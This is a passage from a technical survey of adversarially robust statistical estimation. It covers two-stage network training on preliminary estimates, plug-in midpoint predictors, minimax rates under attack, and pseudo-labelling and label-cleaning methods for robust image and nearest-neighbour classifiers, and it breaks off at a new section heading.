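With three neighbours, the largest error of Ŷ is about two noise standard deviations, or about 2 in the one-coordinate case with noise variance 1. The true function ranges from about −0.69 to 0.69, so a constant prediction of zero would have a smaller sup-norm error. An exact copy of Ŷ would therefore do badly at every sample size. If the network did well, it must have smoothed out some of the noise in Ŷ, an effect the theorem does not describe.

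Comparing the network with Ŷ itself would have shown whether this happened, but the nearest-neighbour estimate was not among the three methods.

### What the network adds

The main objection to the theorem is that its optimal rate requires a preliminary estimate that already attains that rate. Such an estimate is as close to f\* everywhere as the minimax rate allows. The second stage can add error, and its guarantee is slightly weaker. With nearest neighbours, the bound on ζₙ² contains one factor of log n, while the bound for the network contains two. If the goal is robust prediction, an analyst can also compute a predictor from the data without a network, as Peng and Yang do with local polynomials.

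One possible reason to train the network anyway is that it is compact. A nearest-neighbour estimate has to store the whole data set and search it for every prediction. The network in Corollary 4 has at most about (WL)² weights, which is of order n^(d/(2β+d)). With a million observations and β = 1, that is about 100 weights for one coordinate and 46,000 for seven, ignoring constants. This is an advantage over nearest neighbours, but a B-spline fit needs a similar number of coefficients. Imaizumi did not measure the advantage, and the simulated networks had roughly as many weights as the largest one-coordinate data set had numbers.

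Another reason is that some applications need a network, for example as a differentiable component of a larger system. For these, the theorem shows that a ReLU network can attain the best sup-norm rate, which least-squares training does not generally achieve. But the guarantee depends only on how closely the network matches Ŷ everywhere, so any other training method that achieved an equally close match would give the same guarantee.

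A network might also improve on Ŷ by using structure that the estimate misses. Suppose f\* is a sum of seven one-variable functions. A nearest-neighbour estimate cannot use this structure, and its squared error shrinks only like n^(−2/9) when β = 1. The network could represent the sum efficiently, but it is trained on Ŷ instead of the recorded targets. It may still smooth away some of the errors in Ŷ if it is not flexible enough to fit them, but neither the theorem nor the simulations show that it does.

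The theorem is a weak reason to prefer the two-stage method to its own first stage, but it is more convincing as an explanation of why ordinary adversarial training fails. The same min-max procedure can be inconsistent when the targets are fixed and noisy, but converges when they are accurate and change with the input, so the search for worst inputs does not cause the inconsistency.

### Later work without a preliminary estimate

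Imaizumi released the paper as a preprint in July 2023, and it does not appear to have a journal version. Ding and colleagues cite it for one of the few sup-norm guarantees for ReLU networks, but say the guarantee is limited because it requires a preliminary estimate, which they call a "uniformly consistent pilot estimator". Their own networks, which use smooth activations, do not need one.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, obtain a guarantee that holds under attack, using a single stage of training. They fit a ReLU network to the recorded targets by least squares, without perturbing the inputs, and add a penalty on the network's maximum slope. Computing this slope exactly is generally intractable, so they penalise an upper bound on it, a product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices.

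The usual product can greatly overstate the slope. They give the example of a small network that computes a tent-shaped function with slope 1. Chaining m copies of it leaves the function unchanged, but the usual product grows to 2^m. Their version accounts for pairs of units that cannot be active at the same time and stays at 1.

They proved that the penalised network attains the minimax rate for mean squared error up to logarithmic factors, while the expected bound on its slope does not grow with the sample or the network's depth. If an attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to η, and the right answer is the true value at the original input, the expected worst-case squared error is at most

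C (rₙ + η²),

where rₙ is the rate without an attack. For functions with a bounded slope, Imaizumi's sup-norm guarantee leads to a bound of the same form. On this measure, the one-stage method therefore does as well without a preliminary estimate or a search for worst inputs.

However, its assumptions are stricter. The smoothness of f\* must exceed d/2 + 1, which is 4.5 for seven coordinates, whereas nearest neighbours followed by Imaizumi's method need only a bounded slope. The result also bounds the error averaged over inputs, not the sup-norm error. A sup-norm guarantee follows if the slope is bounded, but its rate is much slower in high dimensions.

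In simulations with 500 observations, Shi, Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of network with and without the penalty. For one function of two coordinates, with a noise standard deviation of 0.4, the penalty reduced the steepest measured slope from 25.0 to 7.3 (the true function's is 8.9) and the mean squared error from 0.041 to 0.034. For the one-coordinate version, the penalty reduced the slope from 34.3 to 15.2 (the true value is 12.6) and left the error almost unchanged at 0.011.

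## Robust estimators computed directly from a preliminary estimate

Adversarial training is not necessary when a good preliminary estimate is available. A plug-in estimator also starts by fitting a preliminary estimate, then computes the robust predictor from it by a formula or a simple minimisation. Most of this work assumes that the correct answer for a perturbed input is the true value at the original input, as when someone has tampered with a reading. Under this assumption, the true function is usually not the best predictor, so the second step deliberately produces a predictor that differs from the preliminary estimate.

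### Linear regression

Suppose the target is a linear function of p Gaussian inputs plus noise, and an attacker can move the inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to r. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, showed that the expected worst-case squared error of a coefficient vector θ is

a² + 2√(2/π) r a b + r²b².

Here b is the length of θ, and a is the root-mean-square gap between θ's predictions and the true function at unperturbed inputs. The formula for clean original-point targets in the one-variable example is a special case. The formula has no noise term because it compares θ with the true function.

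Their method has two stages:

1. Estimate the true coefficients θ₀ and the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs, for example by least squares and the sample covariance.
2. Put both estimates into the formula and find the θ that minimises it. (The printed version of this step omits the factor r² from the last term.)

The minimiser is (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ₀, which shrinks the true coefficients θ₀ in the same way as ridge regression. If the inputs are uncorrelated, it multiplies the coefficient of an input with variance v by v/(v + λ). The radius determines λ. The minimiser equals θ₀, with λ = 0, when the radius is below a lower threshold, and it is zero when the radius is above an upper one. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, these thresholds are about 0.80 and 1.25.

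Shrinkage is uneven when the input variances differ. For two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 0.25 and true coefficients of 1, a radius of about 1.35 gives λ = 1 and best coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2. The worst-case error is then about 2.6, compared with about 3.7 for the true coefficients. The attack is large relative to the second input's normal variation, so a robust predictor relies on that input much less.

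The result depends heavily on the first stage. In one simulation, Xing and colleagues used 200 observations of 300 inputs, only ten of which affected the target. At radius 1, with Σ known, the lowest possible worst-case error was 0.78. The two-stage method had a worst-case error of 0.99 when it started from the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero. When it started from least squares, the error was 2.71, worse than the 1.89 from predicting zero for every input.

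Estimating Σ adds error even if the targets contain no noise, because the best shrinkage depends on Σ. Unlabelled inputs reduce this error. In the same simulation, estimating Σ raised the lasso-based figure from 0.99 to 1.14.

### Other norms and the factor of 1.11

*Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) extended the two-stage method to attacks measured in any norm. The formula is the same except that b becomes the dual norm of θ, the most an attack of size 1 can change the prediction. For ℓ∞ attacks, b is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

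With ℓ∞ attacks, keeping many small coefficients can add more worst-case error than it removes. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, one true coefficient is 1 and a hundred others are 0.05. The absolute coefficients sum to 6, so an attack of size 0.2 gives the true coefficients a worst-case squared error of 1.44. Setting the hundred small coefficients to zero lowers the error to 0.45.

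Scetbon and Dohmatob minimise a simpler expression, (a + rb)², instead of the exact error. It is never smaller than the exact error, and the ratio between the two is greatest when a = rb, where it equals

4 / (2 + 2√(2/π)) = 2 / (1 + √(2/π)) ≈ 1.11.

With θ₀ and Σ known, the minimiser of the simpler expression therefore has a worst-case error at most about 11% above that of the best linear predictor. They use this expression because they regard the exact error as non-convex, but it is convex for every norm, since it averages maxima of convex functions of θ. So an analyst could minimise the exact error directly and avoid the extra error. The simpler expression is still easier to work with. For ℓ∞ attacks and uncorrelated inputs, its solution shrinks each coefficient towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to the input's variance, stopping at zero.

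When the analyst has to estimate θ₀ and Σ, the errors in those estimates, e₁ and e₂, carry over to the final estimate. Scetbon and Dohmatob's theorem adds a term of order e₁² + e₂² to the bound, but this order seems too optimistic. Suppose there is one input with variance 1, the true coefficient is 1, the preliminary estimate is 1.05 (so e₁ is 0.05) and the radius is 0.5. Stage two leaves the estimate at 1.05, and the simpler expression rises from its minimum of 0.25 to 0.33. That increase is about 1.6 times e₁, while e₁² is only 0.0025. Xing and colleagues' expansion also contains a term proportional to e₁. The inherited error therefore shrinks like 1/√n in such cases, rather than 1/n.

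Stage two also requires knowing the attacker's norm. With unlimited data and Euclidean attacks, ordinary gradient descent that starts from zero and stops at the right moment has an error within a factor of 1.69 of the lowest possible. But Scetbon and Dohmatob constructed attacks that can move one input much further than another, and under these attacks the same procedure's error can exceed the best predictor's by an arbitrarily large factor.

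### The midpoint formula

In their paper on minimax rates, accepted by *Statistica Sinica*, Peng and Yang derived the ideal predictor under sup-norm error for functions of any shape. Their loss is the largest gap between f\*(x) and the prediction at x′, over all original inputs x and all positions x′ to which an attack could move x.

The derivation looks at the attack from the predictor's side:

1. Fix the observed input x′ and consider every original x that the attacker could have moved there.
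2. Let M and m be the largest and smallest values of f\* among those originals.
3. A prediction c then has a worst error of max(M − c, c − m), which equals |c − (M + m)/2| + (M − m)/2.
4. Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero at the midpoint, c = (M + m)/2.

The loss at x′ is therefore at least half the range, (M − m)/2, even when f\* is known exactly. The ideal loss is the largest half-range in the domain.

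For f\*(x) = x² on [0, 1] and a radius of 0.1, an observed input of 0.5 could have come from anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The true value is then between 0.16 and 0.36, and the ideal prediction is 0.26.

| Observed input | Possible true values | Ideal prediction | Its worst error | Worst error of x² itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
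| 1.0 | 0.81 to 1 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.19 |

The largest unavoidable loss over the domain is 0.18, at an input of 0.9. Predicting x² without correction gives a loss of 0.19, so the midpoint formula reduces it by only 0.01. The formula is also less accurate when there is no attack, predicting 0.905 instead of 1 at x = 1.

Since f\* is unknown, the plug-in estimator takes the midpoint of a preliminary estimate instead. An estimate within ε of f\* everywhere has local maxima and minima within ε of the true ones, so its midpoints are also within ε of the ideal predictions. This gives Peng and Yang's upper bound:

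expected loss under attack ≤ expected sup-norm error of the estimate + ideal loss.

In the example, an estimate accurate to 0.05 guarantees a loss of at most 0.23. The inequality holds for any function and any estimate, and the input density affects only how accurate the estimate can be. For the lower bound, every estimator's expected loss is at least its sup-norm error without an attack, and at least the ideal loss. The best possible rate is therefore the sum of the ordinary minimax rate and the largest ideal loss in the class of functions.

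The same reasoning shows that the midpoint step is not needed to attain this rate. The true value at x′ lies between m and M, so predicting it gives an error of at most M − m, twice the unavoidable error. An uncorrected estimate therefore has a loss of at most its sup-norm error plus twice the ideal loss. The midpoint step can halve the attack's contribution to the loss, as it does near a sudden jump in f\*, but when f\* is a straight line it makes no difference away from the edges of the domain.

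In simulations with two inputs, Peng and Yang compared the plug-in estimator with the local linear fit it started from. For one function and 200 observations, taking midpoints lowered the error under attack by about a fifth. Adding a ridge penalty to each local fit made almost no difference, because the penalty limits the slope within a fit but not the differences between neighbouring fits.

In Imaizumi's two-point example, ordinary adversarial training predicted roughly zero for both points, which is the midpoint of their true values, −1 and +1. According to the midpoint formula, this is the ideal prediction if the right answer is the one at the original input. The result is a failure only if the aim is to recover f\*.

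### The critical attack size

In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang turn from the largest error to errors averaged over inputs. For squared error, the minimax rate under attack is

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)),

where r is the attack radius, β the smoothness of f\* and d the number of coordinates. The attack changes the rate only if its term is the larger one. The critical radius is therefore n^(−1/(2β+d)) for β up to 1 and n^(−β/(2β+d)) for higher β. With a thousand observations and all constants ignored, it takes these values:

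| Smoothness β | One coordinate | Seven coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The critical radius is largest at β = 1. As β increases to 1, f\* can change less within the attack radius. Above 1, f\* can still have a slope, so the attack term stays at r² while the ordinary error keeps falling. The critical radius is large for seven coordinates because the ordinary error is large enough to hide the effect of the attack, not because the estimator is robust.

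A piecewise local polynomial estimator attains this rate. It divides the cube into cells and fits one polynomial per cell by weighted least squares, using observations within one bandwidth of the cell's centre. The bandwidth and the cell width are both of order max(r, n^(−1/(2β+d))). The usual bandwidth therefore suffices until the attack radius r exceeds the second term, after which the bandwidth grows in proportion to r.

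Choosing the bandwidth this way requires knowing β and r. Peng and Yang's data-driven version avoids this by using Lepski's method, which picks the largest bandwidth whose fit agrees, up to the expected noise, with the fits at all smaller bandwidths. It comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate for squared error and attains the optimal rate for sup-norm error. It does not need r because an estimate that is accurate near every input already limits what an attacker can achieve.

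### Whether adversarial training is optimal

Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training attains the minimax rate. Imaizumi's theorem mostly answers this question for training on preprocessed targets. Under its conditions, the network's sup-norm error shrinks at the minimax rate, so its error under attack is also optimal, up to logarithmic factors.

Imaizumi's counterexample does not settle the question for ordinary adversarial training, because it uses a fixed radius of 0.5, at which no method's error under attack goes to zero. In the earlier straight-line example, noise biased the slope by an amount roughly proportional to the radius. The unavoidable error is also roughly proportional to the radius, so this bias need not worsen the rate.

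Flexible models, however, can lose robustness when they fit the noise. Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that if an estimator fits every recorded target to within a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation, the best achievable rate gains an extra term. For small attacks this term is n r^d, which is proportional to the expected number of training inputs within reach of an attack. With a thousand observations, one coordinate and β = 1, the critical radius falls from about 0.1 to about 0.00001. Once r exceeds roughly n^(−1/d), the worst-case error no longer converges, and for somewhat larger attacks it grows with the sample size.

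The theorem applies to any training method, so a network adversarially trained until it fits nearly every noisy target cannot be optimal. The theorem does not apply to a network that fits a smooth preliminary estimate. In simulations with 80 observations, Peng and Yang compared an ordinary local polynomial fit with one that uses a special weighting to pass through every target. An attack of radius 0.05 raised the median squared error from 0.072 to 0.158 for the ordinary fit, and from 0.093 to 0.827 for the fit that passes through every target.

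TRADES avoids part of the problem because it compares the noisy target only with the prediction at the unperturbed input. Peng and Yang proved that, for squared loss and equal weights on the two terms of the TRADES objective, the objective minus the noise variance is between 0.5 and 5 times the error under attack. With unlimited data, the exact minimiser of the objective would therefore have at most ten times the lowest possible error under attack. The proof does not show how fast a network trained on a finite sample approaches that minimiser.

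*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies networks so wide that training behaves like a linear method. These networks attain the optimal rate under attack without perturbed inputs if training on the recorded targets stops early enough. This result holds for functions in a Sobolev space, a class that limits the average size of derivatives instead of their maximum. The error under attack diverges if training continues until the networks fit the noise.

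An analyst cannot always ignore the attack radius r when estimating Sobolev functions. When the smoothness is at most d/2, a Sobolev function can have an infinitely high spike. Hou and colleagues proved that no single continuous estimator can then attain the optimal rate at every radius. Their estimator for this case removes fluctuations finer than roughly r, so computing it requires knowing r.

### Comparison with training on preprocessed targets

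The midpoint predictor is designed for tampered inputs, whereas a network trained on perturbed-point targets is trained to match f\* everywhere. In the x² example, matching f\* adds at most 0.01 to the worst-case loss under tampering. If the input has really changed, the midpoint predictor is wrong by up to 0.095, while a perfect match to f\* has no error. Unless f\* has jumps or sharp peaks, f\* is therefore the safer target when the analyst doesn't know whether inputs have been tampered with or have really changed.

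The linear methods take little computation, but the midpoint formula requires finding a maximum and a minimum over the attack region for every prediction. With seven coordinates, a grid with ten points per coordinate takes 10 million evaluations. Gradient search is faster, but it can miss the true maximum or minimum, which changes the prediction. Adversarial training does its search during training, so each later prediction takes a single pass through the network.

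The piecewise estimator needs no search, but the number of coefficients in its polynomials grows quickly with the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, a local quadratic has 4.7 million coefficients, far more than the number of training images.

**Knowledge of the attack.** Peng and Yang acknowledge that the midpoint estimator depends on knowing the set of possible perturbations. A wrong guess can make it worse than no correction. In the x² example, assuming a radius of 0.2 when the real one is 0.1 gives a worst-case loss of 0.255, compared with 0.19 for x² itself. The data-driven piecewise estimator does not need this information, and Imaizumi's training radius need not match the attacker's.

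The two approaches can also be combined. The argument that the network copies Ŷ applies to any known target function the network can approximate closely. An analyst who is sure about the attack could therefore train the network to match the midpoints of Ŷ instead of Ŷ. This would move the computationally heavy search from prediction to training.

### Classification needs more smoothing

In regression, an estimate that is accurate everywhere is already close to robust. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, show that such accuracy is not enough for robustness in two-class classification. They measure how far a classifier's error rate under attack exceeds the lowest error rate possible without an attack. Up to a factor of two, this gap equals the classifier's excess error without an attack plus the share of inputs from which an attacker can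 reach both predicted classes.

Zhang and colleagues' classifier estimates the probability of one class with a piecewise polynomial and predicts that class where the estimate is at least one half. Small wiggles around one half barely affect ordinary accuracy, since either answer is nearly as good there. But each time the estimate crosses one half, it creates a strip about 2r wide in which an attacker can flip the prediction. To remove these crossings, they use a bandwidth of order r^(1/(β+1)) when the attack dominates, while regression needs only a bandwidth of order r. For β = 1 and r = 0.01, the bandwidth is 0.1 for classification and 0.01 for regression, ignoring constants.

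They proved that this classifier attains the minimax rate, and they constructed a version that adapts to a range of smoothness levels. They also found that, at some attack sizes, any classifier with the best rate on unaltered inputs has a slower rate under attack than the best achievable one. A preliminary estimate tuned for accuracy on unaltered inputs can therefore be too rough for a robust classifier.

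## Estimated labels in the adversarial training of classifiers

The preliminary estimate for an image classifier is usually another classifier, because piecewise polynomials and midpoint formulas are impractical for photographs. The final classifier is trained adversarially using the first classifier's predictions as labels. Researchers have used such labels to enlarge a training set or to correct its existing labels. For neural networks, neither use has a guarantee like Imaizumi's, and most of the evidence comes from experiments.

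### Labelling extra images

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and unlabelled images are much cheaper than labelled ones. Robust self-training takes advantage of this:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Use it to predict a label ĉ(x) for every unlabelled image x.
3. Train a second classifier f adversarially on all the images, with recorded labels where they exist and predicted labels elsewhere.

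In step 3, the adversarial loss for an unlabelled image is

max { ℓ(f(x′), ĉ(x)) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ h }.

The pseudo-label ĉ(x) is an original-point target, since the first classifier sees only the unperturbed image.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proposed a version of this method in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and Carmon and colleagues did so independently. Uesato and colleagues argued that robustness depends on how smooth a classifier is around natural images, which can be estimated from unlabelled images alone. If adversarial training tolerates some label noise, a model trained on a few labels can supply the rest. They also proved that, in a simple statistical setting with one labelled example, unlabelled data are as good as labelled data up to a constant factor in the sample size. Roughly, if two classes form two separate clouds of points, the unlabelled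 points show where the clouds are, and one label is enough to identify them.

The labels have to come from the original image because the first classifier is unreliable on perturbed images. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly but only 0.8% under attack. In regression terms, its average error is small but its sup-norm error is large. Attacks aimed at the second classifier would fool the first less often than direct attacks would, but it would still be risky to use such a network's predictions on perturbed images as targets. Dong and colleagues could use them because they had trained their frozen classifier adversarially.

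### When self-training preserves ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy even when a perfect and robust predictor exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) illustrated this in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* with a staircase function that rounds its input to the nearest whole number. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the recorded targets contain Gaussian noise. The function is flat within each perturbation region, so perturbing an input does not change its true target.

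With 40 training points, ordinary training finds a straight line that is nearly right at every whole number. Adversarial training has to fit a flat step around each training point, and the resulting curve fits poorly at whole numbers missing from the sample. With 25,000 points, the sample includes every step, and adversarial training fits better than ordinary training. At small sample sizes, adding 1,000 inputs labelled by the ordinary fit removed most of adversarial training's disadvantage.

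The 2020 paper analyses the same effect in linear regression without noise. The model has more coefficients than data points, the perturbations never change the true target, and training finds the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data. In a small example of what can go wrong, the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 1, 10 and 1. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. A perturbation moves it to (1, 1, 0), where the true target is still 1.

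| Training method | Fitted coefficients | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Also fitting the perturbed point | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 |

Fitting the perturbed point nearly triples the error, even though its target is exactly right, because the shortest vector that fits both points divides the weight equally between the first two coefficients, and the second input varies much more than the first. Robust self-training also fits both points, but of all the vectors that do, it yields the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary model, which puts little weight on the second input.

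Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, a self-trained model never has a larger ordinary error than the model that supplied its pseudo-labels, and its error under attack equals its ordinary error. In their geometric proof, the coefficient vectors that fit the data and whose predictions don't change under the perturbations form a flat set, which contains the true coefficients. Self-training moves the first model to the nearest point in that set, which cannot increase its distance from any point in the set, including the true coefficients.

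The argument fails if the targets are noisy, because the flat set no longer contains the true coefficients. If the recorded target in the example is 3 instead of 1, the ordinary model's error is 5 and the self-trained model's is about 7.7. The theorem therefore does not cover noisy targets, the problem preliminary estimates are meant to solve. Its guarantee is also only relative to the first model, which may itself be inaccurate.

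Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from the Tiny Images collection to CIFAR-10. All the networks in the table have the same architecture. The attack took 20 gradient steps within a radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Extra images | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.8% | 95.2% |
| Standard adversarial | No | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| TRADES | No | 55.4% | 84.0% |
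| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 0.3% | 96.4% |
| Consistency only | Yes | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| Robust self-training, standard adversarial | Yes | 58.5% | 91.8% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 63.1% | 89.7% |

The consistency-only method uses the extra images without pseudo-labels from another model, and only penalises the classifier for changing its prediction when an image is perturbed. Compared with TRADES on the labelled images alone, it raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.8 points. Robust self-training with TRADES raised robust accuracy by 7.7 points and ordinary accuracy by 5.7 points. The extra images therefore helped little without pseudo-labels.

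Even with self-training, ordinary accuracy remained at least 3.4 points below that of the ordinary network. Raghunathan and colleagues found that self-training helped ordinary accuracy most when labelled images were scarce. It also helped against rotations and shifts, where adversarial training does not reduce ordinary accuracy. There, it raised robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1% and ordinary accuracy from 95.0% to 95.8%.

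Later models have surpassed these scores, and the best robust accuracy in Bunzel's comparison is 75.28%, on a harder test. No experiment used human labels for the 500,000 extra images, so the results don't show how much the wrong pseudo-labels reduced accuracy.

### Relabelling the training set

Robust self-training leaves errors in the recorded labels alone. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Omnipotent Adversarial Training in the Wild*, try to correct them with a separate labelling network, which they call an oracle. The labelling network and the final classifier have the same architecture, ResNet-18, and train in alternation. Each epoch works as follows:

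1. If the labelling network gives some class a probability of at least 0.8, that class replaces the image's recorded label.
2. For each image, find the 200 images with the most similar internal features. If their most common label matches the label from step 1, treat the image as correctly labelled.
3. Train the labelling network on the images that pass this test. Train it on all the images, without labels, to produce similar features for differently cropped and altered copies of the same image.
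4. Use the labelling network to predict class probabilities for every training image.
5. Train the final classifier adversarially. The search for the worst input uses the most probable class, and the weight update uses the full set of probabilities.

The labelling network receives only the unperturbed image, so its labels are also original-point targets. Unlike Dong and colleagues, Li and colleagues use the estimated label in both the search and the weight update. Their method also includes steps for data sets in which some classes are rare.

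The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, after a given share of the labels is randomly flipped. TE is an earlier method for keeping adversarially trained networks from memorising wrong labels.

| Labels flipped | Standard, best checkpoint | Standard, end | TE, best checkpoint | Relabelling, best checkpoint | Relabelling, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.83% | 41.90% | 50.37% | 48.49% | 47.25% |
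| 20% | 46.83% | 32.78% | 49.12% | 48.13% | 47.05% |
| 40% | 44.88% | 32.44% | 46.80% | 48.58% | 47.57% |
| 60% | 40.70% | 32.65% | 42.50% | 48.57% | 46.91% |
| 80% | Failed | Failed | Failed | 48.14% | 46.91% |

Relabelling makes the result almost independent of the flip rate. With 60% of labels flipped, it also raises ordinary accuracy from 67.0% to 83.0%. The case for relabelling is weaker at low flip rates. With 20% of labels flipped, stopping standard adversarial training at the right moment comes within 1.3 points of relabelling, and TE does better than both. Li and colleagues picked each best checkpoint by its robustness on the test images, which inflates every method's best figures.

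Even with no labels flipped, relabelling ends training 5.4 points above standard training, so some of its benefit at that stage does not come from correcting wrong labels. Li and colleagues attribute this benefit to the labelling network's less certain labels, which reduce robust overfitting, as deliberate label flips did in the NoiLIn experiments.

The neighbour test explains why relabelling can withstand 80% random flips. If all 200 neighbours of a cat picture are cats, about 40 still have the label "cat" at that rate, and the other 160 are divided among nine classes, about 18 each, so "cat" wins the vote. If the errors all favour the same wrong class, the vote fails at a lower flip rate. For example, if 60% of cat labels are changed to "dog", about 120 of the 200 cats would be labelled "dog", so "dog" would win. When Li and colleagues changed labels only to a similar class, the robust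 accuracy of relabelling fell from 48.8% at a flip rate of 40% to 43.1% at 60%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 83.7% to 72.0%.

Relabelling helped much less with real labelling errors than with heavy random flips. On 100,000 pictures from Clothing1M, a data set with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong, it raised robust accuracy at radius 4/255 from 36.9% to 38.4% and ordinary accuracy from 55.2% to 56.1%. The comparison is loose because the images and radius differ from those in the CIFAR-10 tests, but the smaller gain agrees with Paleka and Sanyal's finding that human errors do less damage than random ones.

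Li and colleagues ran their ablations only on correctly labelled data, so it is unclear which parts of the procedure, including the confidence threshold and the neighbour test, matter when labels are wrong. When all classes were equally common, removing the links between the two networks and the correction for rare classes changed robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point. When the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest, the correction raised ordinary accuracy from 63.1% to 74.5%.

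A separate labelling network seems important. SAT, a rival method, corrects labels with the adversarially trained classifier's own predictions. With 60% of labels flipped, it reached 36.3% robust accuracy, lower than standard adversarial training with no correction. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks learn too slowly, and are too unsure of their predictions, to correct labels well. Training the separate network increased the time per epoch from 110 to 155 seconds.

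### Corrupted images and wrong labels together

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions*, also correct labels during adversarial training, but they use adversarial training to defend against poisoning rather than evasion. The attacker has added faint patterns to the training images so that a network trained on them fails on normal images. They perturb the images during training to stop the network relying on these patterns, and they measure accuracy on unaltered test images rather than robust accuracy.

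Their method scores each label by the squared distance between the network's class probabilities and the label. It treats labels with below-average scores as probably correct, then adjusts how many it accepts from each class so that the network does not favour a few classes. It discards the remaining labels and, for those images, uses the network's prediction on a lightly altered copy as the target for heavily altered and perturbed copies. This is again an original-point target.

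The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% of labels wrong, averaged over seven kinds of poisoning.

| Version of the method | Errors depend on the image | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| No adversarial perturbations | 37.9% | 40.6% |
| No selection of labels | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Selection without class balancing | 10.5% | 81.8% |

Class balancing hardly matters when the label errors are random, but when they depend on the image, accuracy falls to chance without it. In the data set with image-dependent errors, 27,634 of the 50,000 recorded labels were for the same class. The network learned that class first, so the labels for that class had the lowest scores and the method accepted them as correct. Further training on these labels made the network favour the class even more.

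Zhang and colleagues assume that the label errors are independent of the planted patterns. They leave the case where an attacker controls both, and could coordinate them, to future work.

### Removing points before nearest-neighbour classification

The effect of cleaning labels is easier to analyse for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Suppose the closest training point with the right label is nearer to an input than any point with another label, by a gap of δ. Moving the input by ε changes every distance by at most ε, so the gap shrinks by at most 2ε, and the one-nearest-neighbour prediction cannot change if ε is below δ/2. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) proves this for Euclidean distance, and the same argument works in any norm that the classifier and the attack share.

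A wrong label removes the gap between the classes for every input near it. Suppose the training points 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 have the label "cat", 0.3 has the wrong label "dog", and the real dogs start at 0.9. The classifier predicts "dog" between 0.25 and 0.35, so an attack of size 0.05 works on any input from 0.2 to 0.4. Without the point at 0.3, it would predict "cat" up to 0.7.

Voting among neighbours is one solution, but it may require a very large number of them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, showed that a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust when it uses on the order of √(dn log n) neighbours, for n training points with d coordinates each. For CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, that is about 41,000 of the 50,000 training images.

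Their alternative is to clean the data and then use a single neighbour. They call a data set r-separated if any two points within distance r of each other have the same label. Their algorithm works in three steps:

1. Use a vote among many neighbours to find the points whose labels, and whose surroundings, are clear. Keep all of these.
2. From the rest, remove as few points as possible to make the whole set r-separated.
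3. Classify new inputs by their single nearest neighbour among the points that remain.

With r = 0.15, the point at 0.3 in the example conflicts with those at 0.2 and 0.4, and removing it resolves both conflicts. Keeping the largest r-separated subset would be easier, but Wang and colleagues found that this subset can be unstable even in large samples.

The guarantee also requires new inputs to lie close to the training data. If an input is at distance s from a correctly labelled point, any point with a different label is more than r − s away. The gap between these two distances is then at least r − 2s, and the prediction is safe against attacks smaller than r/2 − s. CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value. Protection at the usual radius of about 0.03 would therefore require a training image of the right class within about 0.07 of the test image at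 every pixel. Few photographs are likely to have such a close match.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, extended the idea to other classifiers, including decision trees and random forests. Their method, adversarial pruning, removes training points until those with different labels are well separated, then trains any of these classifiers on the rest. In their experiments, it matched or beat defences designed for particular classifiers. They also derived the classifier with the best possible accuracy under attack and showed that pruning approximates it from a finite sample. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers trained on pruned data approach this optimal classifier as the sample grows.

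Pruning deletes suspect labels instead of replacing them, so it cannot introduce new wrong labels, but it can delete correct ones. For example, a correctly labelled dog that looks like a cat conflicts with the labels of the cats around it, just as a mislabelled cat does.

### When pseudo-labels are confidently wrong

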